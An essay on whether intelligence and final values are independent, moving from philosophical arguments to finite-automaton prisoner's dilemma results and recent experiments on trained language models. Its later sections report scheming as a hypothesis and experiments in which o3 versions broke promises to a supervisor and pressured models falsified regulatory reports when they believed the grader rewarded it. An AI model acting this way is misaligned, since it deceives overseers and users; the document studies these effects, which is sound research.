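Values carry over easily when a new theory only adds detail to the old one. Someone who learns that water is H2O can still want a glass of it just as much. But Taylor argues that new theories in physics have not simply added detail to the old ones, so old values must be distorted somewhat to fit the new terms. A mind could look for the translation that distorts its values least, but it would first have to choose how to measure distortion, and that choice looks more like another preference than a matter of rationality.

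Wei Dai, who has written about the same problem, replied that the lack of a satisfactory solution so far is very weak evidence that none exists. Human experience is mixed on whether new beliefs change values. In the discussion of a later essay, one commenter observed that physics students don't usually change their taste in art when they learn quantum mechanics, and another answered that gaining or losing a belief in God can certainly change people's goals. When a new theory forces a choice, two minds may choose differently, so the argument gives a reason to expect values to change but no reason to expect them to converge.

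### Values that change on reflection

A doctor might accept a treatment described as saving 200 of 600 patients, but refuse the same treatment described as letting 400 of them die. Once the doctor notices that the two descriptions are equivalent, they have to give up at least one of these judgements. Taylor argues that we discover many such symmetries by thinking. For example, someone who believes their survival depends on keeping the same atoms may stop caring about this when they learn that swapping one atom for an identical one changes nothing.

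Taylor finds it hard to see such changes as new beliefs added to a fixed set of values, and notes that people who have thought more about these arguments are more likely to accept them. That could be partly because people who already like neat principles are more willing to spend time on such questions. Symmetry also doesn't determine which judgement the doctor should give up, and a mind that values only paperclips may have no conflicting judgements to resolve.

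Inconsistent preferences can also lose an agent money. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink it started with, three pence poorer. Taylor infers that highly intelligent agents will tend to have consistent preferences, while less intelligent ones can't, because checking all their preferences for consistency takes too much computing. So the form of an agent's values depends on its intelligence, but this doesn't determine their content, since an agent can have perfectly consistent preferences about tea or about paperclips. Taylor accepts this and considers it the main objection to the diagonal view.

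### Trading beliefs for values

Taylor's next argument starts from the fact that an agent's beliefs and values can change together without affecting anything it does. Abram Demski's *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* credits the basic observation to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, and gives an example with two paths and two equally likely worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp.

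Traveller 1 in the table has Demski's original numbers. For traveller 2, we double the weight of Left World and halve the value of everything in it. The weights were equal and are now two to one, so the probabilities become 2/3 for Left World and 1/3 for the other world.

| | Traveller 1 | Traveller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Left World | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Value of the city | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value of the bandits | −1 | −0.5 |
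| Probability of Right World | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Value of the village | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of the swamp | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Expected value of going left | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Expected value of going right | −0.25 | −0.17 |

Both travellers go left. The first thinks the worlds are equally likely but has twice as much at stake in Left World, while the second has the same amount at stake in each but thinks Left World is twice as likely. If they find a signpost that is three times as likely to stand in Left World, the first traveller's odds on Left World become 3 to 1 and the second's 6 to 1, but they still make the same choices. We could forbid this trade between probability and value by insisting that a prize is worth the same in every world. Demski notes that the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for decision-making rule such trades out, but considers this cheating.

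Taylor reasons that nobody thinks beliefs are independent of intelligence, so if we can exchange beliefs for values, values probably aren't independent of it either. Taylor rates this argument as weaker than the one from consistency, and the travellers example shows why. An observer can draw the line between beliefs and values in more than one place, but each traveller's values stayed fixed when the signpost changed their beliefs. A mind could likewise keep the same division forever.

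Taylor uses logical induction to argue that limited minds won't all reach the same values. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A growing number of programs bet on the statements in a kind of market, where the prices serve as probabilities and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some of the statements can never be proved or refuted, so different markets can give them different probabilities forever. Their prices still move as the programs discover connections with other statements. If minds judged the worth of outcomes in the same way, thinking would keep changing their values without leading them all to the same ones.

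A designer could try to prevent this by fixing the goal separately, outside the market. Taylor replies that such simple divisions tend to fail when the system has a lot of computing power. A large enough search over programs may find one that is itself an agent and does well on the searcher's test only to further its own goal. A commenter was confident that designers could build something like an immune system against such programs. If they can, this argument shows that fixed values need protection, not that they are impossible.

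Taylor very roughly guesses that intelligence and values are 3 degrees apart, which is almost diagonal. The same commenter suggested 60 degrees. Taylor admits that it isn't clear what such an angle would measure.

### Would the most capable minds want only to grow?

The British philosopher Nick Land, whose writings inspired many of Taylor's thoughts on the subject, defends the diagonal. He argues that capable minds come to want self-preservation, resources and greater intelligence for their own sake, not just as means to other ends.

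The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace reposted Land's writings on the subject and then developed the argument in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026). The essay concedes that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maker could exist, but argues that it might not survive competition. A paperclip maker has to translate its goal into each new theory of the world, resist changes that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips, and hold off rivals that don't have these burdens. Even a small handicap could ruin it. If a rival starts with equal resources and gains 1 per cent a year on it, the rival will have about 2.7 times as many after a century and about 21,000 times as many after a thousand years.

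The essay's main evidence is that humans, who evolved drives for food, status and exploration, went on to build rockets and particle colliders. This is good evidence that goals can broaden as intelligence grows, but weaker evidence that they all broaden towards intelligence, because people have also used their intelligence to create opera, monasteries and casinos.

The most direct objection is that a goal can be useful to every mind without becoming any mind's final goal. A patient paperclip maker could make no paperclips until it had outgrown its rivals, and until then it would act as a mind devoted to growth would. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* argues that any competent agent must be good at pursuing one thing on the way to another without spoiling a later step, because this is so common in thinking. In the essay, lumpenspace accepts that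 a paperclip maker could pursue growth as a means, but doubts that its devotion to paperclips would survive repeated changes in its theories and in itself. The case then depends on how many resources a mind needs to preserve a goal through such changes, which the essay does not estimate.

The essay also suggests that a mind clever enough to conquer everything would notice that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter answered that people know their own values are accidents of evolution and care about them anyway.

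Another objection is that thinking uses energy. The scarcity that leads minds to prefer short programs also penalises any intelligence that uses more energy than it helps obtain, so a simpler competitor may win. Ants are very successful with tiny brains. One commenter argued that the most natural winner might be a locust-like swarm of machines with just enough intelligence to spread through space and consume whatever energy they find. lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the world, and would lose if they were. Taylor added that the winning side in such a contest would probably combine many kinds of mind, including very intelligent ones. These replies are plausible as long as more intelligence keeps opening up new resources. If that ever stops, selection would favour whatever level of intelligence does the job with the least energy.

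A single agent might also defeat all its rivals and end the competition. lumpenspace calls this the strongest objection, and replies that such an agent would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee. But it could want intelligence only as a means to these things. It could also pursue an inefficient goal, since no rival would be left to overtake it.

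Other commenters complained that the essay argues against a view nobody holds. They take strong orthogonality to be about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch, and they think it obvious that competition favours some goals over others. On that reading, the essay's claim could be true without refuting the thesis. But resource-limited minds mostly come from evolution or training, so for them it matters more which goals those processes favour than which goals an ideal designer could install.

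### Could coherence make a mind ethical?

None of this shows that the favoured values would be kind. The philosopher Steve Petersen offers a more hopeful argument in *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017). Nobody can write out human-friendly goals in full, so a superintelligent system with complex final goals would probably have to learn them. Petersen argues that such a system must in effect reason about what its goals are, and would look for the account that makes them most coherent, much as a scientist looks for a simple theory that fits scattered observations.

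To plan, an agent must consider what its later selves will want. A superintelligence that could copy and rewrite itself would see especially clearly that there is no sharp line between its own goals and those of other agents. Petersen thinks that if it reasoned coherently about all these goals, its reasoning could be ethical.

This argument doesn't apply to the paperclip maker, whose goal is simple, already coherent and doesn't depend on what counts as itself. Even for a system with complex goals, a blurred line between itself and others could have the opposite effect, leading it to conclude that its later selves matter as little to it as strangers do.

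Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014) sets out a range of possibilities, from shared moral knowledge to no such knowledge at all:

1. There are facts about what everyone should want, and most advanced civilisations discover them and come to share the same preferences.
2. Such facts exist and motivate part of most intelligent minds, but other parts want other things, so minds end up with some shared values and some peculiar ones.
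3. There are no facts about what everyone should want, but there is a right way to turn confused drives and intuitions into consistent preferences.
4. There is no right way to do that either, but each person who reflected for long enough would settle on stable values of their own.
5. Reflection doesn't settle, and where it leads may depend on something as trivial as the order in which a person hears the arguments.
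6. There aren't even facts about what is rational.

In the discussion of the obliqueness essay, Taylor called the first of these roughly right and the third roughly Yudkowsky's view. But the essay warns that obliqueness doesn't make superintelligent systems morally good or moral realism true. Selection could also make minds agree even if there were no facts about what they should want, because the minds that wanted other things had died out. So even if every advanced civilisation had the same values, that wouldn't show that the values were correct.

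### Human values may be too complicated

Yudkowsky thinks simplicity leads away from what people care about. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that human values have many parts, and that losing even one could ruin the future. A mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

A simplicity prior favours such omissions. If a full description of human values takes 1,000 bits and the part about boredom takes 50, the version without boredom is 2^50 (about a quadrillion) times as likely. Each further omission multiplies this ratio.

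Simplifying can go wrong even from a principle that sounds moral. "Produce as much pleasure as possible" is short and coherent, and it treats everyone alike. But the most efficient way to follow it might be to replace people with vast numbers of identical minds, each just complex enough to feel one pleasure. Petersen's search for coherence could lead to that future, which most people would reject.

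In reply to Yudkowsky, lumpenspace agrees that human values are fragile but doubts that they are the only route to anything worthwhile, since other kinds of mind might produce their own understanding and beauty. That is possible, but selection favors beauty only when it helps a mind survive or grow, and the swarm of locusts would have almost none.

The complexity of human values also depends on the reference machine. A mind that has never met people might need an enormous number of bits to describe them. A mind that already predicts people well contains much of that description, and might need only a short addition, such as "do what these people would want". But "do the opposite" and "use what they want to control them" are about as short. A preference for short programs would therefore give such a mind hardly any more reason to adopt human values than to work against them.

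## Tests of value selection in repeated games and trained networks

A preference for short programs favors neither kind values nor unkind ones, but competition or training might favor one. Since the 1980s, economists have studied a very simple kind of competition, in which strategies for a game compete instead of minds. More recently, researchers have begun to measure how training changes what large AI models seem to aim for.

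### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two players who each maximize their own score get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

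Players who meet repeatedly can respond to each other's earlier moves. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Someone who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in every later round, which is much worse in the long run than earning 3 points per round by cooperating.

Economists often represent a strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state has a move and a rule for which state to enter next, depending on what the other player did. The number of states measures the strategy's complexity. Always cooperating or always defecting takes one state. Tit-for-tat takes two, one for each move. A strategy that punishes a defection for three rounds and then forgives takes four.

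In a very long game, these are the average points per round:

| Strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat (2 states) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Always-cooperate (1 state) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Always-defect (1 state) | 1 | 5 | 1 |

### When each state has a price

Suppose each state lowers a player's score by 0.01 points per round, much as memory uses a brain's energy. In a population of tit-for-tat players, everyone earns 3 and loses 0.02 for their two states. A player who switches to always-cooperate still earns 3, because nobody defects first, but loses only 0.01, so always-cooperate spreads. Once half the players have switched, someone who always defects also averages 3, earning 5 against those who always cooperate and 1 against the rest. Past that point defection scores highest, and it can spread until everyone earns 1.

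The saving that starts this looks harmless. Tit-for-tat's second state holds its threat to punish, and nobody needs the threat while everyone cooperates.

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that the problem isn't peculiar to tit-for-tat. He assumed that players care first about their average payoff and prefer machines with fewer states only when payoffs are tied. He also required that neither player could gain by changing machines, at the start or in any later round. Under these conditions, steady cooperation can't last. If players didn't care about the number of states, they could sustain almost any pattern that gave both of them more than mutual defection does. Rubinstein compares the lost threats to social institutions and human abilities that decay when people don't use them regularly.

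Rubinstein's proof starts from the fact that the play of two finite machines must eventually repeat. Suppose that, in the repeating part, one player makes the same move in two successive rounds while the other changes moves. The first player is using an extra state only to keep count, and could drop it by treating the other player's change as a signal. So in a stable pair, both players always change moves together. Either their moves always match, with both cooperating or both defecting, or they take turns exploiting each other. Rubinstein then rules out every pattern of matching moves except permanent defection.

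The remaining option is for the players to take turns defecting. If one defects in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, each averages 2.5 points, less than the 3 they would get from cooperating but much better than the 1 they would get from both defecting. A player whose turn it is to defect keeps defecting until the other player cooperates. This threat keeps both players taking turns, and it needs no extra state because the player punishes with the same state it uses for its normal turn to defect.

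The turns needn't be equal. A player who is exploited in three rounds out of four averages 1.25 points, which is still more than 1, while the other player averages 3.75. A shortage of states therefore permits some joint gain, but it doesn't favour a fair division.

### Two opposite results about evolution

The stable outcomes depend heavily on the requirement that neither player would want to change machines later. If players choose their machines once and for all, they can keep a threat in the machine by using it at the start. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein, 1988) studied this kind of choice and found that penalizing extra states still excludes many outcomes, while permanent defection remains stable.

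In *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* (1992), Binmore and Samuelson reached a more cooperative result with a machine called tat-for-tit. It defects first and changes its move whenever its partner defects, so two such machines defect once and then cooperate forever. A machine that always cooperates can't invade this population, because tat-for-tit would defect against it in every round.

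Always-defect is a more serious threat to tat-for-tit. It earns 1 and 5 in alternate rounds, an average of 3, which is the same as the cooperators get, so these payoffs would require a longer punishment. Rubinstein's own examples use payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so always-defect averages only 1.5 against tat-for-tit, while cooperators get 2.

Binmore and Samuelson proved that a population of tat-for-tit machines can satisfy a modified definition of evolutionary stability. They then allowed populations that mixed several kinds of machine, and concluded that only "utilitarian" outcomes, those with the highest total payoff, survive.

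Volij (2002) reached the opposite conclusion in *In Defense of Defect*. When players use complexity to break ties, the only evolutionarily stable machine is the one that always defects. It is also the only stochastically stable machine if complexity is capped, which means that a population with very rare random changes would spend nearly all its time defecting.

The two results differ because states are counted at different points. When a few tit-for-tat players enter a population of defectors, each loses the first round against a defector and then earns 1 per round, so over an endless game its average is the same as a defector's. When two newcomers meet, each earns 3 per round. Binmore and Samuelson compare the payoffs from both kinds of meeting before they count states, so tit-for-tat can invade. Volij counts states as soon as the payoffs against the defectors are tied, so the newcomers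 lose before their payoffs against each other are compared.

How much a penalty for memory affects cooperation depends on the size of the penalty. If it is a hundredth of a point per state, tit-for-tat players do better than defectors when more than one in 200 of their games is with another tit-for-tat player. In a mostly cooperative population, tit-for-tat's second state adds more points than the penalty removes if more than one opponent in 100 always defects. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain when the penalty is small, when cooperators often meet each other and when there are a few defectors, because players then have occasion to carry out their threats.

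Impatience also favours defection. In *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, Schlag (1993) penalised each state in a player's automaton and assumed that players value later rounds less, so the newcomer's loss in the first round counts. He found that permanent defection is the only stable set that includes a pure strategy, one that doesn't randomise its moves.

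### A limit that helps cooperation

A fixed limit on the number of states can have the opposite effect from a penalty for each state. Suppose two players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. Nothing follows the last round, so each should defect in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can then bring about cooperation in round 100, so they should defect in round 99 too, and so on back to the first round.

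Suppose each player is limited to machines with at most 99 states, and both use one that cooperates until the other defects and then always defects. A player could gain only by defecting in round 100, the last. Defecting in round 99 brings 5 + 1 points over the last two rounds, the same total as the 3 + 3 from cooperating, and defecting earlier is worse than cooperating throughout. But a machine that cooperates 99 times and then defects needs 100 states, because it needs a new state each round to keep count. Neither player can use such a machine, so both cooperate to the end.

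Neyman (1998) showed in *Finitely repeated games with finite automata* that limits on complexity can justify cooperation in such games even when the limits are very large. So whether scarcity helps cooperation depends on what the players are short of. Players in Neyman's games lack the memory to plan a betrayal, whereas players in Rubinstein's save memory by giving up the ability to punish one.

### What a strategy reveals about a goal

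The players in these models all want points, and they use their machines, which have no goals of their own, to get them. The games therefore test which machines survive when the values are already fixed. Tit-for-tat could work equally well for someone who cares about fairness and someone who cares only about winning.

We could tell these two players apart by changing the incentives. Suppose they learn that the current round is the last. The player who cooperated for points now has a reason to defect, while the one who values cooperation for its own sake may keep cooperating. Researchers have used the same idea to study the aims of AI models.

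### The dispute over simple goals

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. But many goals can lead to the same scores. The model's goal might be to do what its developers intended or to get a high score. It might also have an entirely different goal and behave well for the time being.

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined several reasons for expecting the last of these, which he called scheming. One was that training may favour simple goals. A model with almost any ambitious long-term goal has a reason to please its trainers, since otherwise they might change the goal. Training could therefore produce the simplest of many such goals, whereas the goal the developers intended is specific and may be complicated. Another reason was the large number of goals that would lead to scheming. Carlsmith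 took both arguments seriously but treated neither as decisive. He thought the difference in simplicity might be small, because a model that already has a concept needs very little more to make it a goal.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that arguments from numbers also lead to false conclusions. For example, if a network learns the right answers for ten of the 16 inputs to a yes-or-no function of four binary digits, 64 functions fit those answers, and only one of them is right about all six remaining inputs. If the 64 were equally likely, we would expect the network to make at least one mistake on those six inputs 63 times in 64. Yet trained networks often do well on new cases, because training greatly favours some functions over others. Belrose and Pope also doubted that a network has a separate place for a goal, which training could fill with one goal or another.

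This is a good answer to an argument that only counts possible goals, but it doesn't answer the argument from simplicity. A bias toward simple functions is a common explanation for why networks handle new cases well. But a mind that computes the simplest function fitting the training data needn't have the simplest goal. The two sides relied mainly on argument and analogy, since few experiments at the time tested this directly.

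*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent learned simple behaviours first, then more complex ones that lost less reward. The agent had to find the shortest path to a piece of cheese, which was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the others. At first it moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was.

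The agent learned the simple rule first but later dropped it, because the rule kept failing when the cheese wasn't in the corner. If the cheese had always been there, the rewards would not have pushed the agent to the third stage. A simple substitute for the intended goal is most likely to persist when following it doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

What counts as simple also depends on the learner. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, with more than 100 training histories, and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features influenced what the agents pursued in those environments. Two learners that notice different features could therefore learn different goals from the same rewards.

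### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model disposed to do good work and one disposed to seek a high score behave alike as long as the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing models' beliefs about what the grader rewards. It defines "reward-seeking" as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

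Højmark and colleagues started with harmless choices of programming style. In Python, for example, a programmer can put text in single or double quotation marks without changing how the program runs. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, about a world in which the grader gives higher scores for single quotation marks while users prefer double ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks.

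If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader likes, the model is following the grader over the users. The documents had to describe the preferences of both the grader and the users, because in early trials that mentioned only one party, models tended to assume that the others wanted the same thing. A change of style then didn't show whom the model was trying to please.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party each time. When they set the grader against users, the grader-pleasing version's use of one coding style differed by 81 percentage points between the two sets of documents. The test was less successful with the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of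 tasks. The researchers think this version had learned its role poorly.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a training run for capabilities, with no safety training. For each stage they made 36 altered copies, one for each combination of three points of style, six pairs of parties and two directions of disagreement. The parties included the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. They expected European Union law to matter little to a programmer's choice of quotation marks.

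Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the early one did, whether the other party was users, leadership or the law. Preferences changed comparatively little when the grader wasn't one of the two parties, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone. The increase in siding with the grader was large on short Python tasks but small or uncertain on some more realistic ones.

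Quotation marks are a trivial matter, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
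| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was far more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would score well, and far less honest when it didn't. Someone who tested it only under the first belief would have thought training had improved its character. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

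Training that rewarded cheating on tests had a similar effect. It raised gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 percentage points to 86, and Kimi K2.5's from 2 to 15.

These figures are strong evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but they don't suggest that all models end up equally sensitive. Even before any training in cheating, the two unmodified models were 31 points apart. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a smaller attempt at replication, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different to produce it, or the effect may be less general than the o3 results suggest.

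The test also does not show that a high score is a model's final goal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to observe what a model does when approval no longer helps it achieve any other goal.

### Why varied training might favour one broad aim

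A trait can spread during training without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. According to the equation, a trait becomes more common when it correlates with success.

Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers contain jokes. Answers with jokes are correct 60 per cent of the time, the others are correct 40 per cent of the time, and each correct answer is equally likely to be reinforced in training. Of every 100 answers, 12 are correct with jokes and 32 are correct without, so answers with jokes make up 27 per cent of those reinforced. Jokes become more common even though the grader doesn't score them. This can't happen if the model never jokes, because training then has no answers with jokes to reinforce.

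In a small simulation where reward depended only on the quality of actions, a trait linked to good actions became more common and one linked to bad actions became rarer. Similarly, training can make a goal more common without anyone choosing to reward it, if the behaviour it produces tends to score well and the model already acts on it sometimes.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring these pressures. It predicts that, with total compute held constant, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

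An invented example shows why. Suppose training consists of 1,000 reinforcements, each of which multiplies the odds of the strategy behind it by 1.01. Reward-seeking starts out a thousand times less likely than a habit that suits only one kind of task. If there is only one kind of task, either strategy would gain a factor of about 21,000 from all 1,000 reinforcements, so reward-seeking stays a thousand times less likely. With ten kinds of task, each local habit gets only 100 reinforcements, which multiply its odds by 2.7. Reward-seeking works in all ten, so it can still gain the full factor of 21,000 and end up nearly eight times as likely as each local habit.

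*Physics of RL* analyses a more careful toy model that shows the same tendency. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to prevail. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is almost a straight line.

This is close to Minsky's economic principle, because a strategy that a mind can reuse everywhere makes better use of limited training than many separate ones. But arithmetic and careful reading of instructions also help with many tasks, and a sincere wish to do what the developers intended would also work in every environment. That wish would earn less reward than reward-seeking only where the grader made mistakes or rewarded something the developers didn't want.

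OpenAI found evidence that good traits can spread widely too. Its researchers mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits, including concern for human welfare, into a model's broader training. The model became more truthful and open to correction, and did better on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests for deception and reward hacking. Broad traits may have an advantage, but which one spreads still depends partly on what the trainers reward.

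Economy may also work against scheming. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a schemer and a model that simply wants to do well in training both have a single goal that applies everywhere. But the schemer also has to work out that doing well serves its long-term goal, and watch for occasions when it doesn't. If those occasions never arise during training, this extra reasoning might disappear, much as Rubinstein's players drop a threat they never use. The essay treats reward-seeking as only one of several related goals that would remain. Of two models that aim to do well in training, one might try to please a grader and the other to have its behaviour reinforced.

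Even if all trained models became reward-seekers, their values could conflict, because each would seek its own grader's approval. If one grader rewarded honesty and another rewarded winning at any cost, the two models would behave very differently.

### Do more capable models want the same things?

Researchers can also ask models directly what they prefer. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes experiments that tested whether each language model's choices between outcomes, across many scenarios, fit a utility function. Such a function gives every outcome a number so that the model always prefers the outcome with the higher number.

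A model's choices between pairs of outcomes need not form a consistent ranking. Three outcomes make three pairs, which allow eight patterns of choice. Two of the eight are circular, like the preferences about tea, coffee and juice that lose an agent money. A model that chose at random would therefore be inconsistent a quarter of the time with three outcomes, and much more often with a long list. More capable models came closer to consistency. This agrees with Taylor's expectation that intelligence makes preferences more coherent, but neither the result nor Taylor's argument establishes what the preferences are about.

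*Utility Engineering* also reports that more capable models have more similar preferences. We would expect this if limited minds tend towards particular values, but shared training material could also explain it, as it could for similar representations. The models are all trained on much of what people have written, which is full of human opinions about money, suffering and death. As models get better at predicting this text, they reproduce those opinions more accurately and so become more alike, even if scarcity doesn't favour the values in the text. Companies also train their models to be similar kinds of assistant, and may reward them for similar answers.

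A test to separate these explanations could compare equally able models trained on the writings of very different societies, or in environments with no human opinions. If their preferences still grew alike, shared text couldn't be the reason. The test would have to compare the models' actions as well as their answers, because a model's stated preferences may not guide what it does.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a small project that did something like the reverse, keeping the starting model and the material the same and leaving the reward open. Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself and about moral dilemmas. It then gave each of its answers a reward from 0 to 9, with no instructions about what deserved a high score. Zhong ran this training 60 times, in two sets of 30 that differed only in the wording of the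 reward question.

All 60 models ended up somewhat different. Before training, the model always said that it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. After training, some versions claimed other identities, including Llama-3 and "the Guardian Angel of China". Some claimed to have feelings, some said they loved the universe, and at least one congratulated itself on a perfect score. Zhong cautions that many of the trained models said yes to almost any question, which inflates the number that claimed to be conscious.

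These models had the same size, the same starting knowledge and the same prompts in the same order, but those shared limits didn't lead them to profess the same values. When the reward came only from the models' own judgements, small random differences early in training were apparently enough to make their professed values diverge. However, a persona isn't a final goal, and a model this small may not have stable goals at all.
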